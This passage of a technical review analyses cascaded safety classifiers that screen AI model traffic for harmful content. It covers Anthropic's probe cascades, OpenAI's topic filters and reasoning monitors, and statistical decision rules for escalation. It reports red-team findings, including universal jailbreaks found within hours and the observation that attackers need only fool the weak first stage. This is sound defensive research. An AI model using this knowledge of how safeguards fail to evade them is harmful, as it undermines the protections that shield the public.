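| Small classifier, 5.5% escalated (hypothetical) | 0.333 | 0.055 | 0.388 | 86% |
| Probe, 10% escalated (hypothetical) | about 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | about 0 |
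| Probe, 5.5% escalated (production system) | about 0 | 0.055 | 0.055 | about 0 |

Cunningham and colleagues report the same 77%, which limits how much compute any choice of threshold could have saved in the two-stage cascade. If Anthropic had set the first stage to escalate nothing, the system would have been useless and would still have used 77% as much compute. Halving the escalation rate would have saved less than 12%.

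When the first stage is a probe, compute is proportional to the escalation rate. By the formula, the production system's compute is 0.055 and the two-stage cascade's is 0.433, a ratio of 7.9. Cunningham and colleagues report a roughly eightfold reduction. Replacing the small classifier with a probe accounts for a factor of 4.3, and escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8.

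One reported figure fits the formula less well. The two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, and Cunningham and colleagues attribute a factor of 3 to the newer second-stage model alone. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, while the formula gives 1/0.433, or 2.3. All the inputs are rounded ("approximately one-third", "c.a. 10%"), which may explain some of the gap.

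Sending another 1% of traffic to the larger classifier adds 0.01 to total compute whether the first stage is the small classifier or the probe. That is 2% of the total with the small classifier and 18% with the probe. An operator who puts a fixed price on compute should therefore ignore the first stage's compute, *c*₁, when setting the threshold, but an operator with a fixed budget should account for it, because a first stage that uses less compute leaves more for the second. On the two-stage cascade's compute budget of 0.433, the production system could have escalated 43% of traffic. Anthropic instead used nearly all of the gain to reduce total compute, and it now puts the overhead at about 1% of the compute for running Claude Opus 4. In the worked example, escalating more than 17% of traffic reduced recall, so using the whole budget might not have caught more attacks.

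A year earlier, in 2025, Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) compared several first stages in front of the same second stage, a classifier as large as the guarded model. It used the same cost formula, with *g* measured on harmless prompts only. Some of the costs are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the actual architecture secret. The table gives each first stage's cost as a percentage of the second stage's, and the share of traffic that could be escalated under two budgets, calculated from that cost.

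| First stage | Cost | Escalation possible with a budget of 10% | Escalation possible with a budget of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with moving average | 0.1% | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| Small separate model | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Guarded model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | 5.75% | 0.75% |
| Medium separate model | 9% | 1% | none |
| Large separate model | 25% | none | none |

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that the probe and the retrained layer made the best first stages, and that either could reduce computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The retrained layer was the more accurate classifier, about as good as the large separate model. Below a budget of 5%, though, the probe worked better as a first stage, because the retrained layer uses almost the entire budget before the second stage has checked anything (last column).

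They compared designs by average recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. This avoids the noise of a single operating point, but the operator still has to choose one. Some cascades did slightly better than the second stage alone, as in the worked example and apparently for the same reason. At very strict first-stage thresholds the result reversed, and a cascade could do worse than its first stage alone. A cascade treats everything its first stage doesn't escalate as harmless, so a strict threshold discards attacks that the first stage ranked as fairly suspicious.

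The attackers in that study were attacking other classifiers, so none of them had targeted the probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that a cascade might be easier to defeat than its test results suggest, since an attacker only has to fool the weak first stage. The later campaign against the production system tested this concern more directly. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, attackers found the single vulnerability listed in the earlier table, which took its finder 30 hours.

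### OpenAI's topic filters

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card (July 2025) describes a cascade in which a fast classifier first checks only whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether the reply gives dangerous help, such as advice on making a pathogen spread more easily, or merely explains some science.

OpenAI set the first threshold so that the filter would recognise at least 95% of biology-related content in a sample resembling ordinary traffic. It then tested the two stages separately.

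| Stage | What it detects | Test data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | Biology-related content | Sample resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology content | Deliberately difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The cascade's recall for dangerous content is not necessarily 80%, the product of the two recalls, because the first recall is measured on all biology, most of which is harmless. The 4% that the filter misses might contain no dangerous content, or a good deal if people with bad intentions disguise the subject. The 95% target has the same weakness because it is a stage-wise target for a different label from the one the cascade is meant to detect. Even a filter that meets it exactly could have almost any recall for dangerous content.

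The second figure, 84% of attacks caught, depends heavily on the test data, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card (August 2025) reports on the same monitor, which OpenAI reused without further testing of its own. Outsiders on a red-teaming platform submitted 277 jailbreaks. OpenAI reviewed 60 of them and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two weren't really harmful.

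A topic filter also has a minimum escalation rate, set by how much of the traffic is on its topic. If a share *b* of traffic concerns biology, the filter escalates *b* × 0.960 / 0.737, or about 1.3*b*. On a service where 2% of traffic is about biology, that is 2.6% of all traffic. Even a perfect filter would escalate the full 2%, including harmless questions such as a student's about mitosis, and a stricter threshold can push the rate below 2% only by missing some biology. Anthropic's first stages detect harm, so they have no such minimum. But a topic filter has an easier task, because an attacker has to hide what the conversation is about, which is presumably harder than hiding why they want to know.

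OpenAI extended the design to cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card (March 2026) and *GPT-5.5* system card (April 2026) describe the same two stages but give no recall for either. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports recall for the cascade as a whole. It also describes a new first stage for the larger GPT-5.6 models, which combines topic classifiers that read text with others that read the model's activations, much as Anthropic's probe does. Content flagged by any of these classifiers goes to the second stage. This rule can only increase the first stage's recall and its escalation rate. Two filters that each escalate 3% of traffic will together escalate between 3% and 6%, depending on how much they overlap, so the thresholds of all the filters have to be set with the combined rate in mind.

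The cascade scans prompts and replies, and OpenAI reports recall for each.

| Subject | Prompts | Replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the three figures in each row come from the same conversations, they show how much the two scans overlap. If the scans missed conversations independently, together they would catch 98.7% of dangerous biology conversations and 94.9% of dangerous cybersecurity ones. In cybersecurity, scanning prompts adds less than one percentage point to what scanning replies catches. When one scan misses a conversation, the other usually does too, so lowering the prompt threshold would probably gain little there unless it caught conversations that the reply scan misses.

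Recall on a fixed set of examples is also a poor measure of how well a cascade resists an attacker who keeps trying. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. For GPT-5.6, it found more universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers saw much more than a real attacker would, including the second-stage monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels, so these times aren't comparable with the 30 hours that one of Anthropic's testers needed.

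### Changing what an error costs

OpenAI moved to a much more cautious setting with GPT-5.6. Its cybersecurity safeguards for the largest model block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models did, which OpenAI acknowledges creates friction for harmless users. To compensate, OpenAI lets users easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. If a wrongful refusal then means a slightly worse answer instead of none, it does less damage than the worked example assumed, where a 0.1% limit on false positives implied that one missed attack was as bad as 94 wrongful refusals. The operator can therefore justify a lower threshold even if it considers a missed attack no worse than before.

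With GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI kept the two stages but went further in treating users differently. For accounts it considers risky, the model refuses a wider range of requests and the monitoring systems take more context into account. Vetted security researchers and biologists can get help that the safeguards would otherwise block. Different settings for different groups make sense because the base rate of harmful messages differs between them. The invented cascade in the first section had a precision of only 8%, but the same thresholds would give 90% among accounts where one message in 100 is harmful, so they could be lowered for those accounts.

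SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured the combined effect of each model's own refusals and its safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse (its recall), compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests (its false positive rate), compared with 1%. OpenAI had also retrained the model, so the cascade doesn't account for all of the change. But users see only the combined result, and SecureBio's test is one of the few published measurements that give both error rates for it.

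The classifiers can also run while the user is reading. According to the *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning model for content moderation in the background and steps in later if the model finds something unsafe. Escalation then uses compute but doesn't make the user wait, which favours a first stage that escalates more readily. But the user may see some harmful content before the system stops it, so this approach is better suited to material that does little damage in a few seconds than to, say, a synthesis route for a nerve agent.

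## What would the best decision rule be if the score distributions were known?

The worked example compared only AND cascades, the best of which caught 58.3% of harmful messages while flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. An operator who knew exactly how often each score occurs among harmful and harmless messages could look for a better rule that need not be an AND cascade. Statisticians worked out the form of the best rule long before safety classifiers existed.

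### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, looked for the test that most often rejects a false hypothesis, among tests that reject a true one equally often. For a safety classifier, the hypothesis is that a message is harmless, so wrongly rejecting it is a false positive and correctly rejecting it counts towards recall.

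Let *x* be the evidence about a message, which may be one score or several. Let *f*₀(*x*) be the density of *x* among harmless messages, meaning how common that value is, and *f*₁(*x*) its density among harmful ones. The likelihood ratio is

*L*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*)

According to the lemma, flagging a message whenever *L*(*x*) > *k* gives the highest recall possible at a given false positive rate, which the operator sets by choosing *k*.

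The proof is short. Call *A* the set of values that this rule flags, and *B* the set that some rival rule flags, with a false positive rate no higher than *A*'s. Values in both sets contribute equally to both rules, so only the differences matter. Everything in *A* but not *B* has *f*₁ > *kf*₀, and everything in *B* but not *A* has *f*₁ ≤ *kf*₀. Adding these up gives

*R*(*A*) − *R*(*B*) ≥ *k* · [*F*(*A*) − *F*(*B*)] ≥ 0

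*L*(*x*) is the recall gained per unit of false positive rate by flagging at *x*. The operator should flag where *L*(*x*) is highest first, and continue until the false positive rate reaches its limit.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a message is harmful are the base-rate odds multiplied by *L*(*x*), so ranking messages by likelihood ratio is the same as ranking them by probability of harm. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* uses this equivalence to combine two diagnostic tests. The probability of disease given both results rises with the likelihood ratio, so either works equally well as the combined score.

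### When one threshold is enough

In the worked example, a stage's scores are normal with variance 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless messages and *m* for harmful ones. The likelihood ratio is then exp(*ms* − *m*²/2), which rises with the score *s*. This property, called a monotone likelihood ratio, makes a threshold on the score the best possible rule for that stage. The operator doesn't need to know *m*, because Neyman and Pearson showed that the best region is the same for every mean above the hypothesized one.

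This can fail if harmful scores are more spread out than harmless ones. Suppose harmful scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A score of 2 is 3.7 times as common among harmful messages as among harmless ones, but a score of −4 is about 17 times as common. Harmful messages might score this low if some attackers write in a code that the classifier rates as unusually innocent. The best rule flags both very high and very low scores, which no single threshold on the score can do. An operator could set the threshold on the score's likelihood ratio instead.

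A classifier that gives only a few different scores may have no threshold that uses the whole false-positive limit. Say it grades messages from 1 to 5, and 0.05% of harmless messages get a 5 and another 0.2% get a 4. Flagging only the 5s uses half of a 0.1% limit, while flagging the 4s as well exceeds it. Under the lemma, the best rule is to flag all the 5s and a random quarter of the 4s. Randomizing makes no difference when scores are finely graded, because ties are so rare. When scores are coarse, it raises recall in theory, but an attacker whose message gets a 4 can resubmit it until it isn't flagged.

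### Two scores at once

For two independent scores the likelihood ratios multiply, which in the worked example gives

*L*(*s*₁, *s*₂) = exp(2*s*₁ − 2) · exp(3*s*₂ − 4.5) = exp(2*s*₁ + 3*s*₂ − 6.5)

The best rule therefore flags a message when the weighted sum 2*s*₁ + 3*s*₂ is high enough. On a plot of the two scores, the rule's boundary is a sloping straight line, whereas an AND cascade flags everything above and to the right of a corner. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the line is 2*s*₁ + 3*s*₂ = 11.14, and *L* is about 104 everywhere on that line. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a message on the line has about a 1% chance of being harmful.

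The best AND cascade had thresholds of 0.96 and 2.52. It flags a message with scores of 1.0 and 2.6, a combination 27 times as common among harmful messages as among harmless ones. But it clears a message with scores of 0.5 and 4.0, a combination 665 times as common among harmful messages. Flagging messages like the second instead of messages like the first would raise recall without adding false positives.

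*Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations* (Sewak, Siegfried and Hothorn, 2026) gives a formula for the recall of such a weighted sum. Two independent scores whose class means differ by 2 and 3 standard deviations work as well together as one score whose class means differ by √(2² + 3²) = 3.61. A false positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.09, so recall is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 3.09 − 3.61, or 69.7%.

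That figure assumes both stages run on all traffic. If only messages scoring above 0.96 at the first stage go on to the second, the operator can lower the line slightly, to 10.97, because the first stage has already cleared some harmless messages that fall above the line. Recall, the chance that a harmful message is escalated and falls above the line, is then 65.9%. The table repeats the calculation for other escalation rates, always with 0.1% of harmless messages flagged.

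| Escalated | Compute per message | Recall, AND cascade | Recall, merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| 10% | 3.0 | 57.3% | 62.2% |
| 16.9% | 4.4 | 58.3% | 65.9% |
| 36.1% | 8.2 | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| 100% | 21 | 46.4% | 69.7% |

When 16.9% of traffic is escalated, merging the scores adds 7.6 percentage points of recall without adding compute. Escalating everything would add only another 3.8 points and take almost five times the compute. The AND cascade's recall falls when more than 17% of traffic is escalated. Merging prevents this because the merged score still includes the low first score of a message that only just reached the second stage.

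The weights of 2 and 3 in this example apply to the raw scores. If each classifier's logit is calibrated (equal to the true log odds of harm) and the classifiers make independent errors, the best merged score is the sum of the two logits. Anthropic's production system uses nearly equal weights, 0.55 and 0.45, but this alone doesn't show that either condition holds there.

### What a second score is worth

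So far the operator has had a fixed escalation rate. To find the best rate, we can measure every harm and expense in wrongful refusals. Say that a missed harmful message is as bad as 100 wrongful refusals, close to the 94 implied in the worked example, and that running the second stage once is as bad as *c* wrongful refusals.

After the first score, the message has some probability *p* of being harmful. Clearing it now has an expected cost of 100*p*, and refusing it costs 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/101, or about 1%. To value escalation, the operator works backwards. For each possible second score, the final decision will be whichever is cheaper given both scores. Averaging the resulting cost over the second scores that might come up gives *V*(*p*), the expected cost of errors after escalation. The expected gain is

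*G*(*p*) = min(100*p*, 1 − *p*) − *V*(*p*)

and the operator should escalate when *G*(*p*) > *c*. The table gives the gain in the worked example, with a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| First score | Chance of harm | Best decision without escalation | Expected gain from escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | clear | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.01% | clear | 0.0037 |
| 2 | 0.07% | clear | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.54% | clear | 0.45 |
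| 3.3 | 1% | either | 0.86 |
| 4 | 3.9% | refuse | 0.72 |
| 5 | 23% | refuse | 0.40 |
| 6 | 69% | refuse | 0.086 |
| 7 | 94% | refuse | 0.006 |

If *c* is 0.0037, so that about 270 runs of the second stage count as much as one wrongful refusal, the operator should escalate scores between 1.0 and about 7.2, which covers 16% of harmless traffic. The upper limit has no practical effect, since 7.2 is more than five standard deviations above the average score of harmful messages. The best rule is then a single threshold at the first stage, followed by a merged score.

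Sending a message to a human reviewer might be as bad as 0.4 wrongful refusals. The band of scores sent for review would then shrink to between 2.95 and 5.0, and the first stage would refuse the few messages that score higher, without a second opinion. If getting a second opinion were worse than 0.86 wrongful refusals, the operator should never ask for one.

The gain *G* exceeds the price *c* in at most one band because *V* is concave, meaning that it can only bend downwards. It is concave because the expected cost of any fixed plan for what to do after each second score is a straight line in *p*, and *V*(*p*) is the lowest of these lines at each *p*. The cost without escalation is one straight line up to *p* = 1/101 and another after it. On the first piece, *G* is a straight line minus a concave curve, so it can only bend upwards. It also starts at zero and never goes below zero, so it crosses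 *c* at most once. The same argument, starting from *p* = 1, covers the second piece. Lehmann (2012), in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann*, uses concavity in this way for tests with a fixed cost per observation, and Ekström and Wang (2021), in *Bayesian sequential composite hypothesis testing in discrete time*, describe the same single interval.

This proves that the inputs to escalate fall in one band of *probabilities*. They also fall in one band of scores if the first stage has a monotone likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, where very low scores were also suspicious, the operator would have to escalate two separate ranges of scores.

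The proof also assumes that the second stage is equally informative and costs the same to run, whatever the first score was. Suppose the second stage can't read encoded text, and encoded text usually scores between 2 and 3 at the first stage. Then it may be right to escalate messages that score 1.5 or 3.5 but not one that scores 2.5. A long conversation may also cost too much to escalate at a score that would justify escalating a short one. The operator should still compare the gain with the price, but has to estimate both for each message.

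### When the second stage answers only yes or no

A merged score requires a second score, and some second stages don't provide one. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, treat the equivalent problem in medicine, where a test is either positive or negative and a doctor must decide whether to treat, test or do neither. The test is worth running if the value of its information exceeds its cost and any harm it does to the patient. With the error weights used above, their formulas for the ends of the band become

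*p*_low = (*a*₂ + *c*) / (*a*₂ + 100*r*₂)

*p*_high = (1 − *a*₂ − *c*) / (1 − *a*₂ + 100(1 − *r*₂))

where *r*₂ is the second stage's recall and *a*₂ its false positive rate. In the best AND cascade of the worked example, these were 68.5% and 0.59%. With *c* at 0.0037, the operator should escalate messages whose chance of harm is between 0.014% and 3.0%, which correspond to first scores of 1.17 and 3.88.

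Here the upper threshold does matter, because about 3% of harmful messages score above it. A message that starts with more than a 3% chance of harm would still have about a 1% chance after a "no" from the second stage, which is enough to justify refusing it. The second stage needn't run on such a message because it can't change the decision. This supports the two-threshold probe that Kramár and colleagues put in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gives only a yes or no. The earlier warning about upper thresholds still applies, since this one depends on knowing how rarely harmless messages score above 3.88 (about 1 in 19,000 in the example).

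An operator may have fixed limits on false positives and escalations instead of a set penalty for each one. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) extends the Neyman–Pearson lemma to this case, for systems that can either decide or defer to an expert. The optimal rule gives each limit a weight. For every input, it takes the expected benefit of each action, subtracts the weighted amount the action adds toward each limit, and picks the action with the highest result. A limit on escalation therefore works like a penalty for each escalation, and the operator adjusts the weight until the system escalates exactly as often as permitted.

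Ties may again require randomizing. Charusaie and Samadi prove that without randomizing, finding the exact optimum for a finite set of inputs is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The same difficulty arises in packing a knapsack, where the items worth most per kilogram may not fill the bag exactly. In a stream of millions of messages, each message uses so little of the budget that this difficulty hardly matters.

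### Wald's sequential test

The idea of collecting more evidence only in doubtful cases came from factory inspection. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, in 1929 Dodge and Romig designed schemes in which inspectors took a second sample from a batch only if the first was inconclusive. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) developed a theory for any number of observations.

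Wald's test multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations as they arrive, and continues as long as the product stays between two limits, *A* and *B*. It accepts the hypothesis if the product falls to *A* and rejects it if the product reaches *B*. For a false positive rate *α* and a miss rate *β*, good approximations are

*A* = *β* / (1 − *α*) and *B* = (1 − *β*) / *α*

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error rates as low as the sequential probability ratio test's needs fewer observations on average, whether the hypothesis is true or false. Lehmann gives the example of deciding whether a success rate is 5% or 17%, with error rates of 5% and 10%. A fixed-size test needs 57 trials, while a sequential one needs an average of about 31 if the rate is 5% and 26 if it is 17%.

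A cascade has the same kind of middle band, but Wald's limits don't apply to it. His test assumes an unlimited supply of independent observations that are equally informative and require the same resources. After each one, the tester faces the same problem as at the start, with an updated probability, so the same two limits apply throughout. A cascade has only two or three different classifiers, and rerunning one on the same message mostly repeats its mistakes. The last stage also has to produce a final decision, so it has a single threshold instead of a band.

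*Optimal sequential multiple hypothesis tests* (Novikov, 2008) solves a version closer to a cascade, with a fixed last stage, observations that may depend on each other, and costs that can vary. The solution works backwards from the last stage, where the only option is to stop and choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. At each earlier stage, it compares the cost of stopping with the cost of the next observation plus the expected cost afterwards. Each stage gets its own rule, which may use all the scores so far.

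One of Wald's results does apply to a cascade with any number of stages. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes, derives the inequality *α* ≤ (1 − *β*)/*B*. If a system flags messages only when the joint likelihood ratio is at least *B*, its false positive rate *α* is at most its recall, 1 − *β*, divided by *B*. In the worked example, this bound is 0.697/104, or 0.67%, while the actual rate is 0.1%. The bound would be exact only if every flagged harmful message had a ratio of exactly *B*, and most have ratios far above it. An operator who relied on the bound would therefore set the threshold much too high.

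### Estimated densities, correlated scores and attackers

The true densities are unknown, and they are hardest to estimate where the best rule depends on them most. Of 100,000 harmless calibration messages, only about 100 would lie above the line in the worked example. A deployed cascade also records no second score for messages that its first stage clears. A later section covers how much to allow for such small samples.

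Sewak and colleagues compare ways of estimating the likelihood ratio for medical tests. Logistic regression, the usual choice, fits a weighted sum of the scores without estimating the densities. If the scores are normal with the same variances and correlation in both groups, a weighted sum is the right form, although logistic regression is only two-thirds as efficient as a method that uses the normality. If the correlation differs between the groups, the best boundary is a curve, which logistic regression can't fit unless the analyst adds terms such as the product of the two scores. More flexible methods can find the curve but usually need far more data.

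Correlation also changes how much merging the scores helps. Suppose the two scores in the worked example have the same correlation *r* among harmless messages as among harmful ones. The best weights for the first and second scores are then proportional to 2 − 3*r* and 3 − 2*r*. The merged score's recall on all traffic drops from 69.7% with no correlation to 54.9% with a correlation of 0.3. At a correlation of two-thirds, the first score gets a weight of zero and recall is 46.4%, the same as for the second stage alone. Above that, the first score's weight is negative, so a high first score counts slightly as evidence that the message is harmless, because the second score is then more likely to be high only through an error that both classifiers share.

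Attackers are a more serious problem because they can change *f*₁, which the lemma treats as fixed. Neyman and Pearson recognised that different alternatives to a hypothesis can have different best regions, and wrote that "some further principle must be introduced" to choose between them. They suggested comparing *f*₀(*x*) with the highest density that any of the alternatives gives to *x*, but weren't sure that this was the only good choice. This comparison also requires a list of the alternatives, which an operator facing new attacks doesn't have.

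Suppose attackers find a phrasing that the first stage scores like ordinary traffic, with a mean of 0 instead of 2, while the second stage scores it as before. If the operator keeps the old weights and threshold, merging the scores on all traffic catches 28% of these attacks, compared with 46% for the second stage alone. Of the two cascades that escalate 17% of traffic, the AND cascade catches 12% and the merged-score cascade 11%, because most of the attacks never reach the second stage. Merging the scores therefore gives no protection against an attack that gets past the first stage.

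## Which inputs should be sent to the expensive stage?

The expected-gain rule from the previous section escalates a message when the expected benefit of a second opinion justifies the extra compute. In the worked example, this meant setting a threshold on the first stage's score. But a real second stage is more reliable on some messages than on others, so the system has to estimate the gain for each message before running that stage. It makes this estimate from a signal, a number that takes little compute to produce and that can be compared with a threshold.

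Published cascades use three signals to decide which inputs to escalate. Anthropic's production system, described by Cunningham and colleagues, escalates exchanges with a high *harm score* and clears the rest. *Beyond Linear Probes* uses *uncertainty*, escalating only inputs with scores in the middle. Other systems use an extra small model to predict the *benefit* of escalation, meaning how much the second stage would improve the verdict.

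Which messages to escalate depends partly on what happens to those that aren't escalated. An AND cascade clears them, so the second stage can help only by catching harm. If the second stage is equally reliable on all messages, it is more useful on messages that are more likely to be harmful, so they should be ranked by harm score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggested a two-threshold first stage as a possible improvement on their own cascade. In that design, the first stage's decision to clear or flag a message is final unless the message is escalated, so the second stage can correct false flags as well as misses. Uncertainty is then the more natural signal, since a good classifier makes most of its mistakes near the point where its decision changes.

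When the base rate is low, the two signals select nearly the same messages. With the previous section's costs, the first stage of the worked example is most uncertain at a score of 3.3, and only about 1 in 2,000 harmless messages scores higher. A band around 3.3 that is wide enough to hold 17% of traffic therefore includes nearly every message that scores above 0.96. The signals differ much more on test sets where half the examples are harmful.

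### When uncertainty is enough

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for two fixed classifiers when every error counts the same. It escalates an input *x* if

P(second is right | *x*) − P(first is right | *x*) > *c*

where *c* is the price of running the second classifier, measured in errors. An uncertainty rule looks only at the first classifier's chance of being right, and usually has to take that classifier's word for it. The invented cases below show how this can go wrong.

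| Message | First classifier's stated confidence | Chance the first is right | Chance the second is right | Gain from escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a pancake recipe | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Technical question about solvents | 70% | 70% | 95% | +25 points |
| Borderline request that human labellers disagree about | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Message in a code that the second classifier can't read | 60% | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
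| Attack written as a story | 95% | 30% | 90% | +60 points |

An operator who can escalate only two inputs, and picks those whose verdicts have the lowest confidence, will choose the borderline request and the coded message. This reduces the number of correct verdicts by 0.1 on average, whereas escalating the story and the solvent question would increase it by 0.85.

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that choosing inputs by the first classifier's uncertainty works as well as the best rule if that uncertainty ranks inputs in the same order as the difference between the two classifiers' chances of error. This is true, for example, when the second classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every input. The result assumes that the first classifier's confidence is accurate, so it does not cover the story in the last row.

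They used image classifiers to test three ways of breaking the condition. In one experiment, the second classifier was a specialist, trained on every dog picture in a large collection but only a small share of the other pictures. The uncertainty rule kept sending it pictures of other things, which it was bad at recognising. A second stage trained mainly on English text, or on one type of weapon, would also be a specialist. In another experiment, 10 or 25 of 100 categories had random training labels, and the uncertainty rule wasted second-stage calls on pictures that neither classifier could get right. The last experiment gave some categories 500 training pictures and others only 50, then tested on all categories equally. The larger classifier did better on the rare categories, but the smaller one's confidence was a poor indicator of which pictures belonged to them.

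In all three experiments, a small network trained to predict the difference between the classifiers from the first classifier's output probabilities did better than uncertainty. Those probabilities were enough with 100 or more categories, but a harm classifier outputs a single number, and from that alone a network can only choose which ranges of scores to escalate. Safety systems that predict the benefit of escalating therefore also need the activations or some other description of the message.

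The learned rules gained little when there was no specialist, noise or shift. If the second classifier's probabilities are exactly right, a learned rule that predicts them is repeating the first classifier's task, and is unlikely to do it better without new data. If the second classifier's errors follow no pattern, the learned rule ends up measuring something close to uncertainty. Learned rules can also overfit. When the second classifier was trained on all the dog pictures and 8% of the others, one learned rule did well on its training examples but failed on new ones, even though its network had only 80 hidden units.

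### Escalating the middle of a batch

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a cascade that escalates inputs based on uncertainty. It detects "high-stakes" interactions, where the text suggests that a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. This category is broader than those a refusal system is meant to catch, since medical advice, for example, can be high-stakes without being harmful.

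McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, using about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o. For most experiments they used an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most heavily. They tested it on six other datasets, including clinical notes, chats about harming people and conversations in which a model uses software tools. Half of each dataset was high-stakes. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and the researchers discarded the cases it labelled ambiguous, which probably makes the test easier than real traffic.

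McKenzie and colleagues report most results as AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random high-stakes example scores higher than a random low-stakes one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The two stages in the worked example have AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.98, and the attention probe averaged 0.916. Because AUROC covers every false positive rate, a classifier with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at the low rates that matter for refusals. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues consider the probe better suited to a first stage, where a false positive rate of 20–40% might be acceptable.

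The cascade ranks a whole batch of inputs by probe score, runs a language model on the *k*% closest to the median, and averages the two scores for each of those inputs. The other inputs keep their probe scores. If *k* is 20, the cascade escalates everything between the 40th and 60th percentiles. McKenzie and colleagues used the median because the probe usually underestimates the stakes, so it isn't least reliable at a score of 0.5.

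This cascade often matched a language model's AUROC with a half to a third of the compute. For instance, running a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of inputs did as well as running it on all of them. Even a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, which was worse than the probe, improved the results, presumably because the two made different mistakes. But a prompted model of the same size made the cascade much worse than the probe alone. With the strongest model, prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the cascade saved compute but did not exceed the model's own peak performance.

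McKenzie and colleagues also tried escalating inputs with the highest or lowest scores, but escalating those with middle scores worked most consistently. They still advise against escalating the middle scores in deployment, because the purpose of finding high-stakes inputs there would be to send them on for further checks.

In the worked example, the chance that a message with the median first score is harmful depends heavily on the base rate. If half the messages were harmful, the median would be 1, and a message with that score would be as likely to be harmful as harmless. With one harmful message in 10,000, the median is 0, and a message with that score has a 0.001% chance of being harmful. Escalating the 17% of traffic closest to that median would send 2.4% of harmful messages to the expensive stage, while escalating the 17% with the highest scores sends 85%.

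### Predicting where the second stage helps

In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router to recognise inputs that a small safety classifier gets wrong and a larger one gets right. The classifiers were versions of Llama Guard with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the router took the small one's activations as input. Inputs that only the larger classifier gets right were rare in the training data, so the researchers had a language model write seven paraphrases of each example.

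On one test set, the small classifier had an F1 score of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. F1 combines precision and recall into a number that is high only if both are high. A perfect router, which knows the correct answers, would reach 0.81 while sending 5% of inputs to the large classifier. Running the large classifier on every input scores lower because it gets some inputs wrong that the small one gets right.

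Lee and colleagues measured how well each rule found the inputs worth escalating. The actual router was far from perfect, but its F1 averaged 0.50, against 0.35 for the uncertainty rule. It scored higher on five of the six test sets and lower on the other, a set of examples from OpenAI (0.35 against 0.42).

Part of the router's lead may come from the threshold used for the uncertainty rule, which escalated any input with entropy above 0.5, meaning a harm probability between about 0.11 and 0.89. Lee and colleagues also tried recalibrating the small classifier by dividing its logits by a constant, and the average F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.17. Recalibrating this way doesn't change which inputs are more uncertain than others, so the entire drop must come from keeping the same threshold after the scores were rescaled. A tuned threshold might have made the uncertainty rule more competitive.

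Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, replaced the yes-or-no target with a graded one, which they call delegation value:

*v*(*x*, *y*) = P_expert(*y* | *x*) − P_probe(*y* | *x*)

Here *y* is the correct label, and the expert is the second-stage model. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 and the expert gives it 0.9, the delegation value *v* is +0.6. A negative value means the expert would make the verdict worse. Calculating *v* requires the correct label, which isn't available for a new message, so Pona and colleagues trained a second probe to predict *v* from the same activations that the safety probe reads. The system escalates a message if the prediction exceeds a threshold.

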